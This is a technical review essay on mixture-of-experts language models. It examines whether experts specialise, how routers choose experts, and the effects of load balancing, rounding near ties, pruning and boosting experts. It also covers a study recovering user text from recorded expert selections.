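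Every layer had a committee of one to five experts. The largest share of the routing weight that any committee received was 70.5%, in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Shares ranged from 14% to 67% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 15% to 44% in OLMoE. In the two models whose tokens were examined, the committee experts responded to words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" across subjects.

This concentration is surprising because developers usually train MoE models with load balancing. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Exam questions tend to end similarly regardless of subject, so a router that responds to words and format would choose the same experts for them. A model can use its experts evenly over all tokens and still rely heavily on a few of them for one kind of token.

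They repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. However, many of the members were different from those found on exam questions. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, only 8 of the 28 members from web pages were also members on exam questions. Chance would give about one, so a few experts are probably important for many kinds of text. But most of the members seem to depend on the kind of text, so Wang and colleagues' term "domain-invariant" is too strong.

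They also disabled the committee in one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with disabling other experts.

### The search for a maths expert

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reach the opposite conclusion about subjects. They first divided the tokens of maths questions into important ones, to which the model's prediction was sensitive, and common ones. They then gave each expert $e$ a score:

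$$g(e) = P(e \mid \text{maths}) \times \big[P(\text{important} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

In ten models, Do and colleagues gave an expert a high score if the router often selected it in maths questions and if it received important tokens more often than common ones. They then multiplied the routing weight of each model's highest-scoring expert by 3 and asked the model a sample of maths questions. All ten models improved, by between 3% and 45%, and they concluded that each has at least one expert for maths.

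The score doesn't compare subjects, though. An expert that receives the important words in every kind of text would score as highly for biology or law as for maths, so members of a standing committee could qualify as specialists.

The improvements are also hard to attribute to subject knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B answered 50.2% of chemistry questions correctly at first and 79.2% after Do and colleagues boosted its supposed chemistry experts. Another method, which boosts experts linked to reasoning in general, reached 78.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.8%. Because three different changes gave nearly the same result, the original score was probably low for a reason that had little to do with chemistry.

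Results for biology in GPT-OSS-20B were no clearer. Boosting the 20 highest-scoring experts fivefold raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but boosting only the top 5 or 10 lowered it to about 73%. Reducing the 20 experts' weights to a tenth gave 77.0%, slightly above the original. Differences this small may be noise, and they don't show that these experts specialise in biology. Boosting randomly chosen experts by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

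The number of subject experts also depends on the threshold researchers choose. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) scored the experts of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which processes text and images. At the default threshold, 2,768 experts counted as maths experts, 1,103 as medical experts and 1,290 as specialists in satellite and aerial images. If the model has 48 layers of 128 experts, the maths experts alone make up about 45% of the total. The counts fell smoothly as the threshold rose, so no natural gap separated specialists from the other experts.

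### Facts, units and measures

Whether subject experts exist depends mostly on how specialisation is measured. A router can use an expert more than usual for maths even if the expert mainly handles other subjects. If maths makes up 5% of all tokens and 15% of an expert's, maths is three times as common among that expert's tokens as it is overall, but 85% of its tokens are not maths. Boosting or removing the expert might well affect maths, but its selection would still be weak evidence that a token is mathematical.

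Herbst and colleagues could be right that single neurons inside experts are easier to interpret, even if Lasy and colleagues are also right that the router sends each expert a mixture of inputs. The first claim is about neurons and the second is about whole experts.

Words and meanings both affect routing. How much each contributes varies between models, as the token predictions for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b show, and may also change during training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how far experts divide up text by meaning. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improved, so greater specialisation is not simply a sign of a better model.

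The disagreement over whether experts perform narrow tasks or handle bundles of unrelated tokens is partly factual. Both studies examined OLMoE, but one described the tokens for which an expert produces its largest outputs, and the other described all the tokens it receives. Both descriptions could be correct if an expert produces large outputs for one task and small outputs for many others. Researchers could test this by sampling an expert's tokens in proportion to the size of its output and checking how many fit a single label. If most do, the task label describes most of the expert's output, but if few do, even its large outputs serve a mixture of tasks.

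The evidence for standing committees also leaves open whether the same few experts dominate throughout a text or only where Wang and colleagues looked. Recording the routing at every token of the same exam questions would answer this.

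## Why does a router send a token to one expert rather than another?

A router picks the experts whose learned vectors best match the token's hidden state. The choice therefore depends on how the model represents the token at that layer, and these representations often group texts differently from how people would. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) argues that expert specialisation is a by-product of the hidden states and so is at least as hard to interpret as they are.

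### How a router scores a token

An expert's score is the dot product of its row in the router's matrix and the token's hidden state, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* derives that each time an expert processes a token during training, its row moves a little towards or away from that token's hidden state. If the router doesn't select an expert for a token, the expert doesn't affect the prediction, so the prediction loss doesn't change its row. After enough training, a row is roughly a weighted sum of the hidden states its expert has processed, and a new token scores highly for an expert whose past tokens it resembles.

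The same study tested this account with a router that had no trained weights. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to its own hidden state. A billion-parameter model predicted text only slightly worse with this router than with a learned one, so resemblance to past tokens seems to explain much of what a router does.

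Most of the hidden state has no effect on the scores. With 64 experts, the router's rows span at most 64 directions, while the hidden state may have 2,048. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this fact to split the hidden state exactly in two:

$$h = h^{\mathrm{vis}} + h^{\mathrm{blind}}, \qquad W_r\,h^{\mathrm{blind}} = 0$$

The hidden state that a router receives for a token can be split into two parts. The first lies in the directions spanned by the rows of the router's weight matrix, and it alone determines the scores. The second also goes to the selected experts, but changing it would not change which experts the router selects. In six models, probes showed that information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mainly in the second part, especially in the middle layers. This may be why researchers have found only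 weak links between such features and single routing decisions.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The difference between two tokens' scores is $W_r h_i - W_r h_j = W_r(h_i - h_j)$, so it depends only on the difference between their hidden states. Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound:

$$\|W_r(h_i - h_j)\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|W_r(I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that account for most of the hidden states' size in real text. The first factor on the right is the most the router can stretch a vector in these directions, and the second is how far apart the two tokens are along them. The last term covers the remaining directions, and Wang and colleagues argue that it is usually small enough to neglect. If the router stretches vectors by at most 2 and two hidden states are 0.05 apart, their scores for any expert differ by at most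 0.1.

They checked the pattern in the middle layer of five models, using all pairs of tokens within 16 passages of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores in every model. Pairs with very different hidden states sometimes had different scores and sometimes similar ones.

Wang and colleagues describe similar hidden states as "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but their results support only the claim that they are sufficient. Two tokens can go to the same experts because the model represents them alike, or because they differ only in directions that don't affect the router. Routing to the same experts is therefore weak evidence that the model treats two tokens as the same kind of thing.

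The bound is also loose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual score differences were far below it, so it guarantees little unless two hidden states are very close. The neglected directions also affect routing, at least for lower-ranked experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 largest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

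Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship for whole passages. Among 100 passages of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Hidden states were less similar between a maths passage and a web passage than between two passages from the same collection. Maths and web text can therefore use noticeably different experts even if no expert specialises in maths.

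### Only the gaps between scores matter

Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −1.0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.50, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.02. Adding 3 to every score would not change these probabilities, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor of about 20, which cancels out.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, apply this to the router's matrix. The average of its rows adds the same amount to every expert's score, so they could subtract it from each row without changing which experts the router selects.

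In the example, the top expert leads by only 0.2. If the second expert's score rises by 0.21, the probabilities become about 0.45, 0.46, 0.07 and 0.02. A router that selects one expert would now send the token to a different one, although the probabilities have changed only slightly. A router that selects two would still select the same two, because its selection depends on the larger gap between the second and third scores, 1.8 and 0.1.

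Labzin and colleagues prove that the router selects the same experts if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. The limit is half the gap because the first score may fall while the second rises. In this example, the selection stays the same for changes below 0.1 when the router selects one expert, and for changes below 0.85 when it selects two.

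Near ties become more common as models use more experts. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models and counted a decision as a near tie if the gap at the cut-off was below 1% of the spread of that token's scores. Near ties made up 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts and 23% with 64.

When two experts' scores for a token are nearly equal, a rounding error can determine which one the router selects. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains the model on it. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, so they can send the same token to different experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, gives an example in which one program selects experts 2 and 7 and the other selects 2 and 8. Both systems record the selections made during generation and reuse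 them in training. An explanation of why the token went to expert 7 rather than 8 would have to mention the rounding, since the text is the same in both programs.

Rounding during training can also affect which experts come to handle which tokens. Xin trained one model repeatedly from the same starting weights on the same data, changing only how processors divided the work, which alters the rounding. The resulting models predicted text equally well, but their routers selected different sets of experts in 92% of decisions. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount had almost the same effect. In the first 16 training steps, almost all the selections that changed were near ties. The affected experts then received different training, and the differences spread to other tokens.

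The 92% includes sets in which only one of the four experts changed. The models were also tiny and briefly trained, and switching to a new division of work near the end had little effect. Still, an expert's role seems to depend partly on accidents early in training, even if the finished router behaves consistently.

### What load balancing teaches a router to ignore

Tokens in a text usually have something in common, which can be written as a shared vector $\mu$ in their hidden states:

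$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i, \qquad W_r h_i = W_r\mu + W_r\xi_i$$

Here $\xi_i$ is what distinguishes token $i$ from the rest. If $W_r\mu$ is (3, 0, 0, 0), the first expert starts with a lead of 3 on every token and will receive most of them. Load balancing penalises this. The lead disappears if $W_r\mu$ has the same value for every expert, such as (3, 3, 3, 3), because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the choice. Balancing therefore trains the router to choose experts by how tokens differ rather than by what they all share.

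Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified balancing penalty, assuming that the scores are small. In real training the router also has to help predict text, so they expect the shared vector to have a weaker effect rather than none. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, the hidden states of a passage become more alike with depth, but the router scores do not become noticeably more alike after layer 11, because the router responds only weakly to the shared direction.

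Wang and colleagues did not see this suppression in models such as Trinity-Mini, which balance their experts without a penalty. But these models also used a different training algorithm, Muon, and in Trinity-Mini the hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so there was less for the router to suppress. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the lack of suppression.

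*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* shows how the penalty acts on individual rows. The penalty's formula includes the probability of every expert, selected or not, so each token slightly changes every row. This can give all the rows a common component, which helps explain why balancing makes them more similar. The study treats this similarity as a loss of specialisation, but a common component adds the same amount to every expert's score for a given token, so similar rows could still separate tokens well. A better test would subtract the average row before comparing the rows.

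Whether work counts as shared among the experts depends on which tokens the balancing calculation includes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that most training software calculates balance within a micro-batch, the small part of a batch that a processor handles at once. A micro-batch may contain only a few texts, often on the same subject.

Consider a router with four experts that sends all code to experts 1 and 2 and all recipes to experts 3 and 4, dividing each subject evenly between its two experts. For a batch that is half code and half recipes, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens. If the average probabilities match these shares, the usual penalty is

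$$4 \times (0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2) = 1,$$

which is its value under perfect balance. If one micro-batch contains only code and another only recipes, the penalty for each is

$$4 \times (0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0^2 + 0^2) = 2.$$

The router could lower this to 1 by spreading both code and recipes over all four experts. Training therefore discourages a division by subject, even though that division would be perfectly balanced over the whole batch.

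When a micro-batch contains only code, everything typical of code becomes part of $\mu$. Training then suppresses the information a router would need to send code tokens to the same experts. Wang and colleagues suggest this explains why Qiu and colleagues found that specialisation by subject emerged clearly only when they calculated balance over larger and more varied batches. Micro-batch size also matters for Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that load balancing contributes to superposed specialisation. OLMoE's large full batches do not rule out this suggestion, because the relevant number is how many tokens each balancing calculation covers.

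Other models balance their experts by adding a number, called a bias, to each expert's score. Training raises the bias of an expert that receives too few tokens and lowers the bias of one that receives too many. Suppose two experts have scores of 1.2 and 1.0 and biases of −0.2 and +0.1. Their adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so the router selects the second expert even though the token matches the first one better. In the version that *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* used, the bias affects the selection but not the routing weight, so the routing weights alone would not show why the router selected the second expert.

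### The same word in two contexts

A token's hidden state depends on the token and the text before it, so the router can send the same word to different experts. Wang and colleagues showed this in gpt-oss-20b by placing "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. They found a similar change for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts.

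These are only two examples, and the change in topic, rather than in word meaning, could explain both. Olson and colleagues ran much larger tests, comparing uses of a word with the same meaning to uses with different meanings, and found that meaning had a reliable but small effect. Context can therefore change routing considerably even when word meaning accounts for little of the change.

Ye and colleagues give a clearer example of how a token's function affects routing. They collected 500 occurrences of the colon and recorded the top-ranked expert for each one in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a list or explanation, some separated hours from minutes, and some came before a data type in Python code. The three kinds of colon followed visibly different paths through the experts.

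Some researchers argue for interpreting a token's path, the sequence of experts it passes through, instead of single experts. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through layers 8 to 16 often had related meanings, even in different languages. One path included "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

With 32 experts and nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share a path probably had similar hidden states in every layer. A path gives much more information about a token than a single selection does, but it is also a much longer explanation. Someone would still need to work out what the tokens on each path have in common, and most tokens may follow paths too rare to study.

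### When routing defies simple readings

If routing mainly reflected the problem a text is about, different solutions to the same maths question should use similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions by 60 language models to 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition. They ran all the solutions through the same three MoE models and recorded the routing. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They then compared pairs of solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in either.

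When different models wrote solutions to the same question, the routing of those solutions overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model answered different questions, and considerably higher when one model answered the same question repeatedly. The way a model writes therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does.

The 60% figure means little without these comparisons, because large sets overlap by chance. Two random sets that each contain 80% of the experts would overlap by 67% on average, and two that each contain half would overlap by about 33%. All the questions came from competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that routing is equally insensitive to larger differences in subject.

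Routing during a prompt can also be a poor predictor of routing during the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini three pairs of prompts that were alike in one respect and different in another, such as requests for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts. During the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

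Routing depends on each token's hidden state. Two short requests can therefore be routed similarly while their answers, which contain different words, symbols and ideas, are routed differently. Studies that record routing only on exam questions describe how a model processes the questions, and their results may not apply to how it generates answers.

The last layers of gpt-oss-20b sent a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon to almost the same experts. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most for one handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the text included the model's answers, so the removed experts did contribute.

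This result depends heavily on the model and the format of its input. Gpt-oss begins its answers with the same few tokens whatever the question, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its late hidden states already represent this standard opening. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-trained model that does not write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable effect. The experts selected in a late layer may therefore reflect how the answer will begin more than what the prompt is about. Wang and colleagues could also make expert use converge in other models by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthens the direction that the hidden states share.

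### What routing reveals about a text

Routing can be hard to interpret and still contain a lot of usable information. One example is router confidence, the highest probability a router gives to any expert. Wang and colleagues scrambled or reversed the tokens of 16 web passages and found that average confidence fell. They attribute the drop to hidden states that match the router's learned directions less well, which brings the experts' scores closer together.

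Halving the scores in the earlier example gives 1.0, 0.9, 0.05 and −0.5. The top expert stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so the router's confidence can reveal a change that its choice of expert does not. Low confidence could help flag unusual input. However, scrambled text is an extreme case, and a difference in averages does not show how reliably confidence would identify a single passage.

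Routing weights can also represent the content of a text. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, joined the routing weights of a text's last token in every layer into one list and used it as an embedding, a set of numbers for comparing texts. The table gives average scores on six types of task, such as classifying texts and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Higher scores are better. For these scores, the prompt asked the model to sum up the text in one word.

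| Model | Prompt | Final hidden state | Routing weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | no | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE | no | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Combining the two kinds of embedding always gave the highest score, though neither was consistently better alone. Routing weights must therefore contain useful information that the final hidden state lacks or makes hard to extract. This is plausible because routing weights come from every layer, while the final hidden state is optimized to predict the next token.

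The list of selected experts, even without their weights, can reveal most of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which 4 of 32 experts gpt-oss-20b selected in each of its 24 layers. They trained a separate network to recover the text from these records, and it correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler network that used each token's experts in isolation identified 63.1%, so the first network owed much of its accuracy to the experts selected for neighbouring tokens.

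There are 35,960 ways to select 4 experts from 32, so one layer's selection cannot distinguish all of the model's 201,088 possible tokens, but the selections of 24 layers together easily could. Ye and colleagues found that routing depends little on a token's identity in the middle layers, but more in the earliest and final layers. This is compatible with the layers' combined selections identifying the token.

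The leak matters for privacy when someone else can observe the routing. A company that runs part of a model for another company could record the selected experts and reconstruct what a user asked. Nuriyev and Kulp also cite earlier work that inferred the active experts from a graphics processor's performance counters. Their own attack needed the routing from all 24 layers, as well as 100 million tokens of text with matching routing records from the same model. They did not test whether it transfers to other models or establish how well it works on long texts. Randomly changing some of the recorded experts made the attack less accurate but did not stop it.

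This result also shows why the routing can contain information about a decision without explaining it. If the selected experts reveal nearly every word of a film review, they also reveal whether it is positive. A classifier could then predict the sentiment from the routing even if the model would have reached the same judgement with other experts.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a router's top choice of expert from the part of the hidden state that cannot affect its scores. The probes were right about 67% of the time, because that part is correlated with the part that does determine the choice. Without the router's equation, someone could easily have mistaken this correlation for the reason the router chose that expert.

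## Does being selected show that an expert affected the output?

Selection shows that an expert processed a token, but not that it changed the model's prediction. The expert may have output almost nothing, or another expert might have done the same work in its place. Measuring how much each expert adds to the hidden state is a better test of its effect, and removing the expert is better still. Removal tests have found experts that a model needs for a certain language or task, but have not shown that these experts do nothing else.

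### How much an expert adds

A selected expert adds the vector $g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$ to the token's hidden state, so the size of its contribution depends on both its routing weight $g_i(x)$ and the length of its output vector $E_i(x)$. Suppose a router selects three experts with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their output vectors have lengths of 0.5, 4 and 2. The vectors they add then have lengths of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.2. The second expert adds a vector four times as long as the first expert's, although its weight is half as large.

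The length of the vector an expert adds to the hidden state is a better measure of its effect than its gate weight alone, because the expert can influence the prediction only through that vector. Herbst and colleagues used this length to choose passages for labelling experts.

The size of an expert's contribution still doesn't measure its influence on the output. One expert might add (3, 0) while another adds (−2.9, 0), so two large contributions leave only (0.1, 0). A later layer could also cancel a contribution, or its weights might not respond to that direction at all. The length of the hidden state matters too, since adding a vector of length 3 changes a hidden state of length 10 much more than it changes one of length 300.

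### Tracing an expert's push towards one word

An expert's output can be large and still have nothing to do with the next word. Direct logit attribution therefore measures how far an expert pushes the model towards one particular word. In a transformer, every component adds its output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model normalises this sum and compares it with a vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary to get the word's score. If a linear function $L$ approximates the normalisation, the score is a sum of separate contributions, and expert $i$ contributes

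$$A_{i \to w} = L\big(g_i(x)\,E_i(x)\big) \cdot u_w.$$

Herbst and colleagues used this measure to test their labels for 30 experts in OLMoE, ten picked at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 test sentences based only on the expert's label, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger was the "the" before "room" and the target was "room". The researchers then ranked the expert's contribution to the target word among those of all 64 experts in its layer.

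In most sentences, the expert ranked first or at least among the top eight. The control tested the same experts on sentences written for other experts in the same layer. In 80% of these cases, the router did not select the expert.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so a router that chose at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. The contrast with the matching sentences, where the router consistently selected the experts, is what supports the labels. It is also easy for a selected expert to rank in the top eight by contribution to the target's score. The 56 unselected experts contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that raises the score even slightly ranks above them. Only ranking first shows that an expert raised the score more than the other selected experts did.

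Attribution of this kind is weaker evidence than removing the expert because it follows only the direct path from the expert to the target word's score. The eleven layers after layer 4 in OLMoE all receive a hidden state that includes the expert's output. They could use that output to raise the word's score much further, or cancel its effect. Herbst and colleagues warn that translating the outputs of early layers into words is unreliable.

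Attribution also can't show what would have happened without the expert, since the router would have selected another one that might have promoted the same word. Removing the expert and rerunning the model accounts for both the later layers and the replacement expert. Herbst and colleagues recommend such tests for checking labels, but the trigger-and-target experiment didn't remove any experts.

### Can one expert do the work of six?

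If a model selects six experts but one would be enough, being selected is weak evidence that the other five affected the output. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested this in DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 experts for each token and also has two shared experts that process every token. The paper compared the model's hidden states using all six selected experts with its hidden states using only the highest-weighted one.

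The two versions of the hidden state pointed in very similar directions. Their cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers, where 1 means the same direction. When Chaudhari and colleagues translated the hidden states directly into words, one expert gave roughly the same next word as the whole layer. Using one expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5% on three kinds of text.

The similarity figure is weak evidence because both versions include the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose that hidden state is (10, 0, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1, 0), and all six together add (0, 0, 1). The two contributions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the totals, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. Comparing only what the experts added would be a fairer test.

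Perplexity is more informative because it measures the model's actual predictions, but it is an average. It would also rise by 5% if one token in a hundred became about 130 times less likely and the rest stayed the same. An expert that isn't ranked first could therefore be decisive for a particular token even if the average hardly changes.

The results also don't show that the top expert was important. If none of the selected experts had much effect, keeping one of them would give nearly the same output as keeping all six. Running the model with only its shared experts would test this. Another test would remove the top expert and keep the other five. If the model still performed well, the top expert would be sufficient but not necessary, because the others could replace it.

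### Removing half the experts

Many models have more experts than they need for a given task, so developers remove some to save memory. This practice, called pruning, also tests how well different measures identify the experts that matter. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, analysed what happens when they remove an expert $j$ that the router would have selected. The router selects the next-best expert $i$ instead, and the layer's output changes mainly by the difference between their contributions:

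$$g_j(x)\,E_j(x) - g'_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $g'_i$ is the replacement's routing weight. If the removed expert would have added (2, 1) and the replacement adds (1.8, 1.1), the difference is (0.2, −0.1). This is only a tenth as long as the original contribution, so an expert can add a great deal and still be easy to replace.

Lasby and colleagues could not predict the replacement for every token, so they ranked experts by the size of their own contributions:

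$$\text{score of expert } j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{m=1}^{n_j} \big\lVert g_j(x_m)\,E_j(x_m)\big\rVert.$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_{n_j}$ are the tokens for which the router selects expert $j$. Because the average covers only those tokens, an expert doesn't get a low score merely for running rarely. They calculated the scores on sample texts that included programming tasks, then removed the lowest-scoring half of the experts in each layer without retraining the model. For comparison, they instead removed the half that the router selected least often, or the half that ranked lowest by output size without the routing weight. The table gives average scores on coding tests, from 0 to 1.

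| Model | All experts | Without the least-selected half | Without the half with the smallest outputs | Without the half with the smallest weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |

In the two largest models, removing the half of the experts that the router selected least often almost completely destroyed the ability to write code. Some rarely selected experts must therefore be essential when they do run. Selection frequency is a poor guide to an expert's importance, at least in these two models, while weight times output worked well in all four.

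Even the good results don't show that the removed experts had no effect on code. The smaller model still runs the same number of experts for each token, so the remaining experts may have compensated for the removed ones. Ranking experts by averages can also lead to removing one that matters greatly for a few tokens.

The remaining experts are partly specific to code. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code to choose which experts to keep, coding scores fell sharply, in several cases to zero. When they used code, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost only 3% of its coding score but 30% of its score on multiple-choice questions, which fell from 0.721 to 0.503. The removed experts evidently mattered more for those questions than for code. But the model could still answer about half of the questions, so the experts it kept were not used only for programming.

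### Removing the experts of one language

A removal test is more convincing if it shows that removing the chosen experts harms one task but not others. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, ran such a test for languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded which experts the router selected as the model processed reading passages in ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use. They then prevented the router from selecting one language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers, and gave the model maths problems in eight of the languages.

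The table shows results for six of them. The last two columns give the percentage of answers written in the language of the question.

| Language | Correct, all experts | Correct, without early exclusive experts | Correct, without late exclusive experts | Right language, all experts | Right language, without late exclusive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
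| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Removing the early Swahili experts nearly eliminated correct answers in Swahili but lowered average accuracy in the other seven languages only from 88.7% to 87.1%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the Swahili drop. In the middle layers, removing exclusive experts had little effect on any language except Swahili, where accuracy fell to 48.0%.

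The French results show that the effect researchers find for an expert depends on which part of the output they measure. Without its late French experts, the model solved French problems as well as before but almost never answered in French. A test that scored only the final number would have shown no effect from removing these experts.

The number of exclusive experts differs between languages, which makes the effects harder to compare. Spanish and French have few, so small drops in accuracy for these languages may partly reflect how few experts Chen and colleagues removed. A further control would remove an equal number of other experts that the same language often uses.

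"Exclusive" also means only that, among the ten languages in these passages, one dominated an expert's use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the Swahili experts also process other inputs, such as computer code or chemical names. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about several studies that seem to show specialised experts, including the pruning work. Such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but the task may be a small fraction of what the expert does.

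### Boosting experts across languages

Researchers can also test an expert's effect by making the router select it more often. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the languages a model handled best had middle-layer routing most similar to that of English. They wondered whether a model does worse in other languages partly because its router fails to select the right experts.

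To test whether selected experts affect the output, researchers identified experts that the router selected much more often for English maths or medical text than for general text. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
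| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

The improvements came from boosting maths and medicine experts. Bandarkar and colleagues also identified experts that the router favoured for languages other than English, but neither boosting nor suppressing them raised accuracy. Intervening outside the middle layers or on random sets of experts generally made the models worse, so the gains are unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the router.

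Chen and colleagues found something similar with a different method. When they steered the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B towards experts associated with English, average maths accuracy in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Steering the early or late layers in the same way lowered accuracy.

The gains in both studies are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues adjusted the choice of experts and the strength of the boost for each model, so some of the improvement may come from trying many settings. Maths accuracy in English also fell slightly in all three of their models.

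As in the search for a maths expert, frequent selection for a subject doesn't show that the boosted experts handle only that subject. Bandarkar and colleagues counted an expert as specialised if the router selected it more often for the subject than for general text, by a margin of about 30 percentage points in most cases. At that threshold, no expert counted as both a language expert and a maths or medicine expert. This suggests that the two groups are distinct, but it doesn't show that either group has only one function.

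### Experts for using supplied text

Language models sometimes answer from memory even when a supplied passage gives a different answer. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that help a model follow the passage. They suspected that load balancing prevents the router from selecting the most useful experts. Their method, Router Lens, therefore retrains only the router on questions that come with a passage, then identifies the experts that the retrained router selects most often in each layer.

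Retraining the router without changing the experts had a large effect on the models' answers. On questions whose passages contradict known facts, the share of answers that exactly matched the passage rose from 28.1% to 76.4% in OLMoE and from 42.8% to 71.7% in MiniCPM-MoE. This shows that expert selection can change what a model says. Part of the gain may come from shorter answers, though, because exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

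Bai and colleagues then switched off the experts they had identified. Exact matches fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM-MoE. Switching off the same number of experts that the original router had selected most often did less harm. This comparison is not entirely fair because the retrained router relies less on those experts, so removing them would probably do less damage whatever their role was. Removing a layer's most-used experts would also probably harm most tasks.

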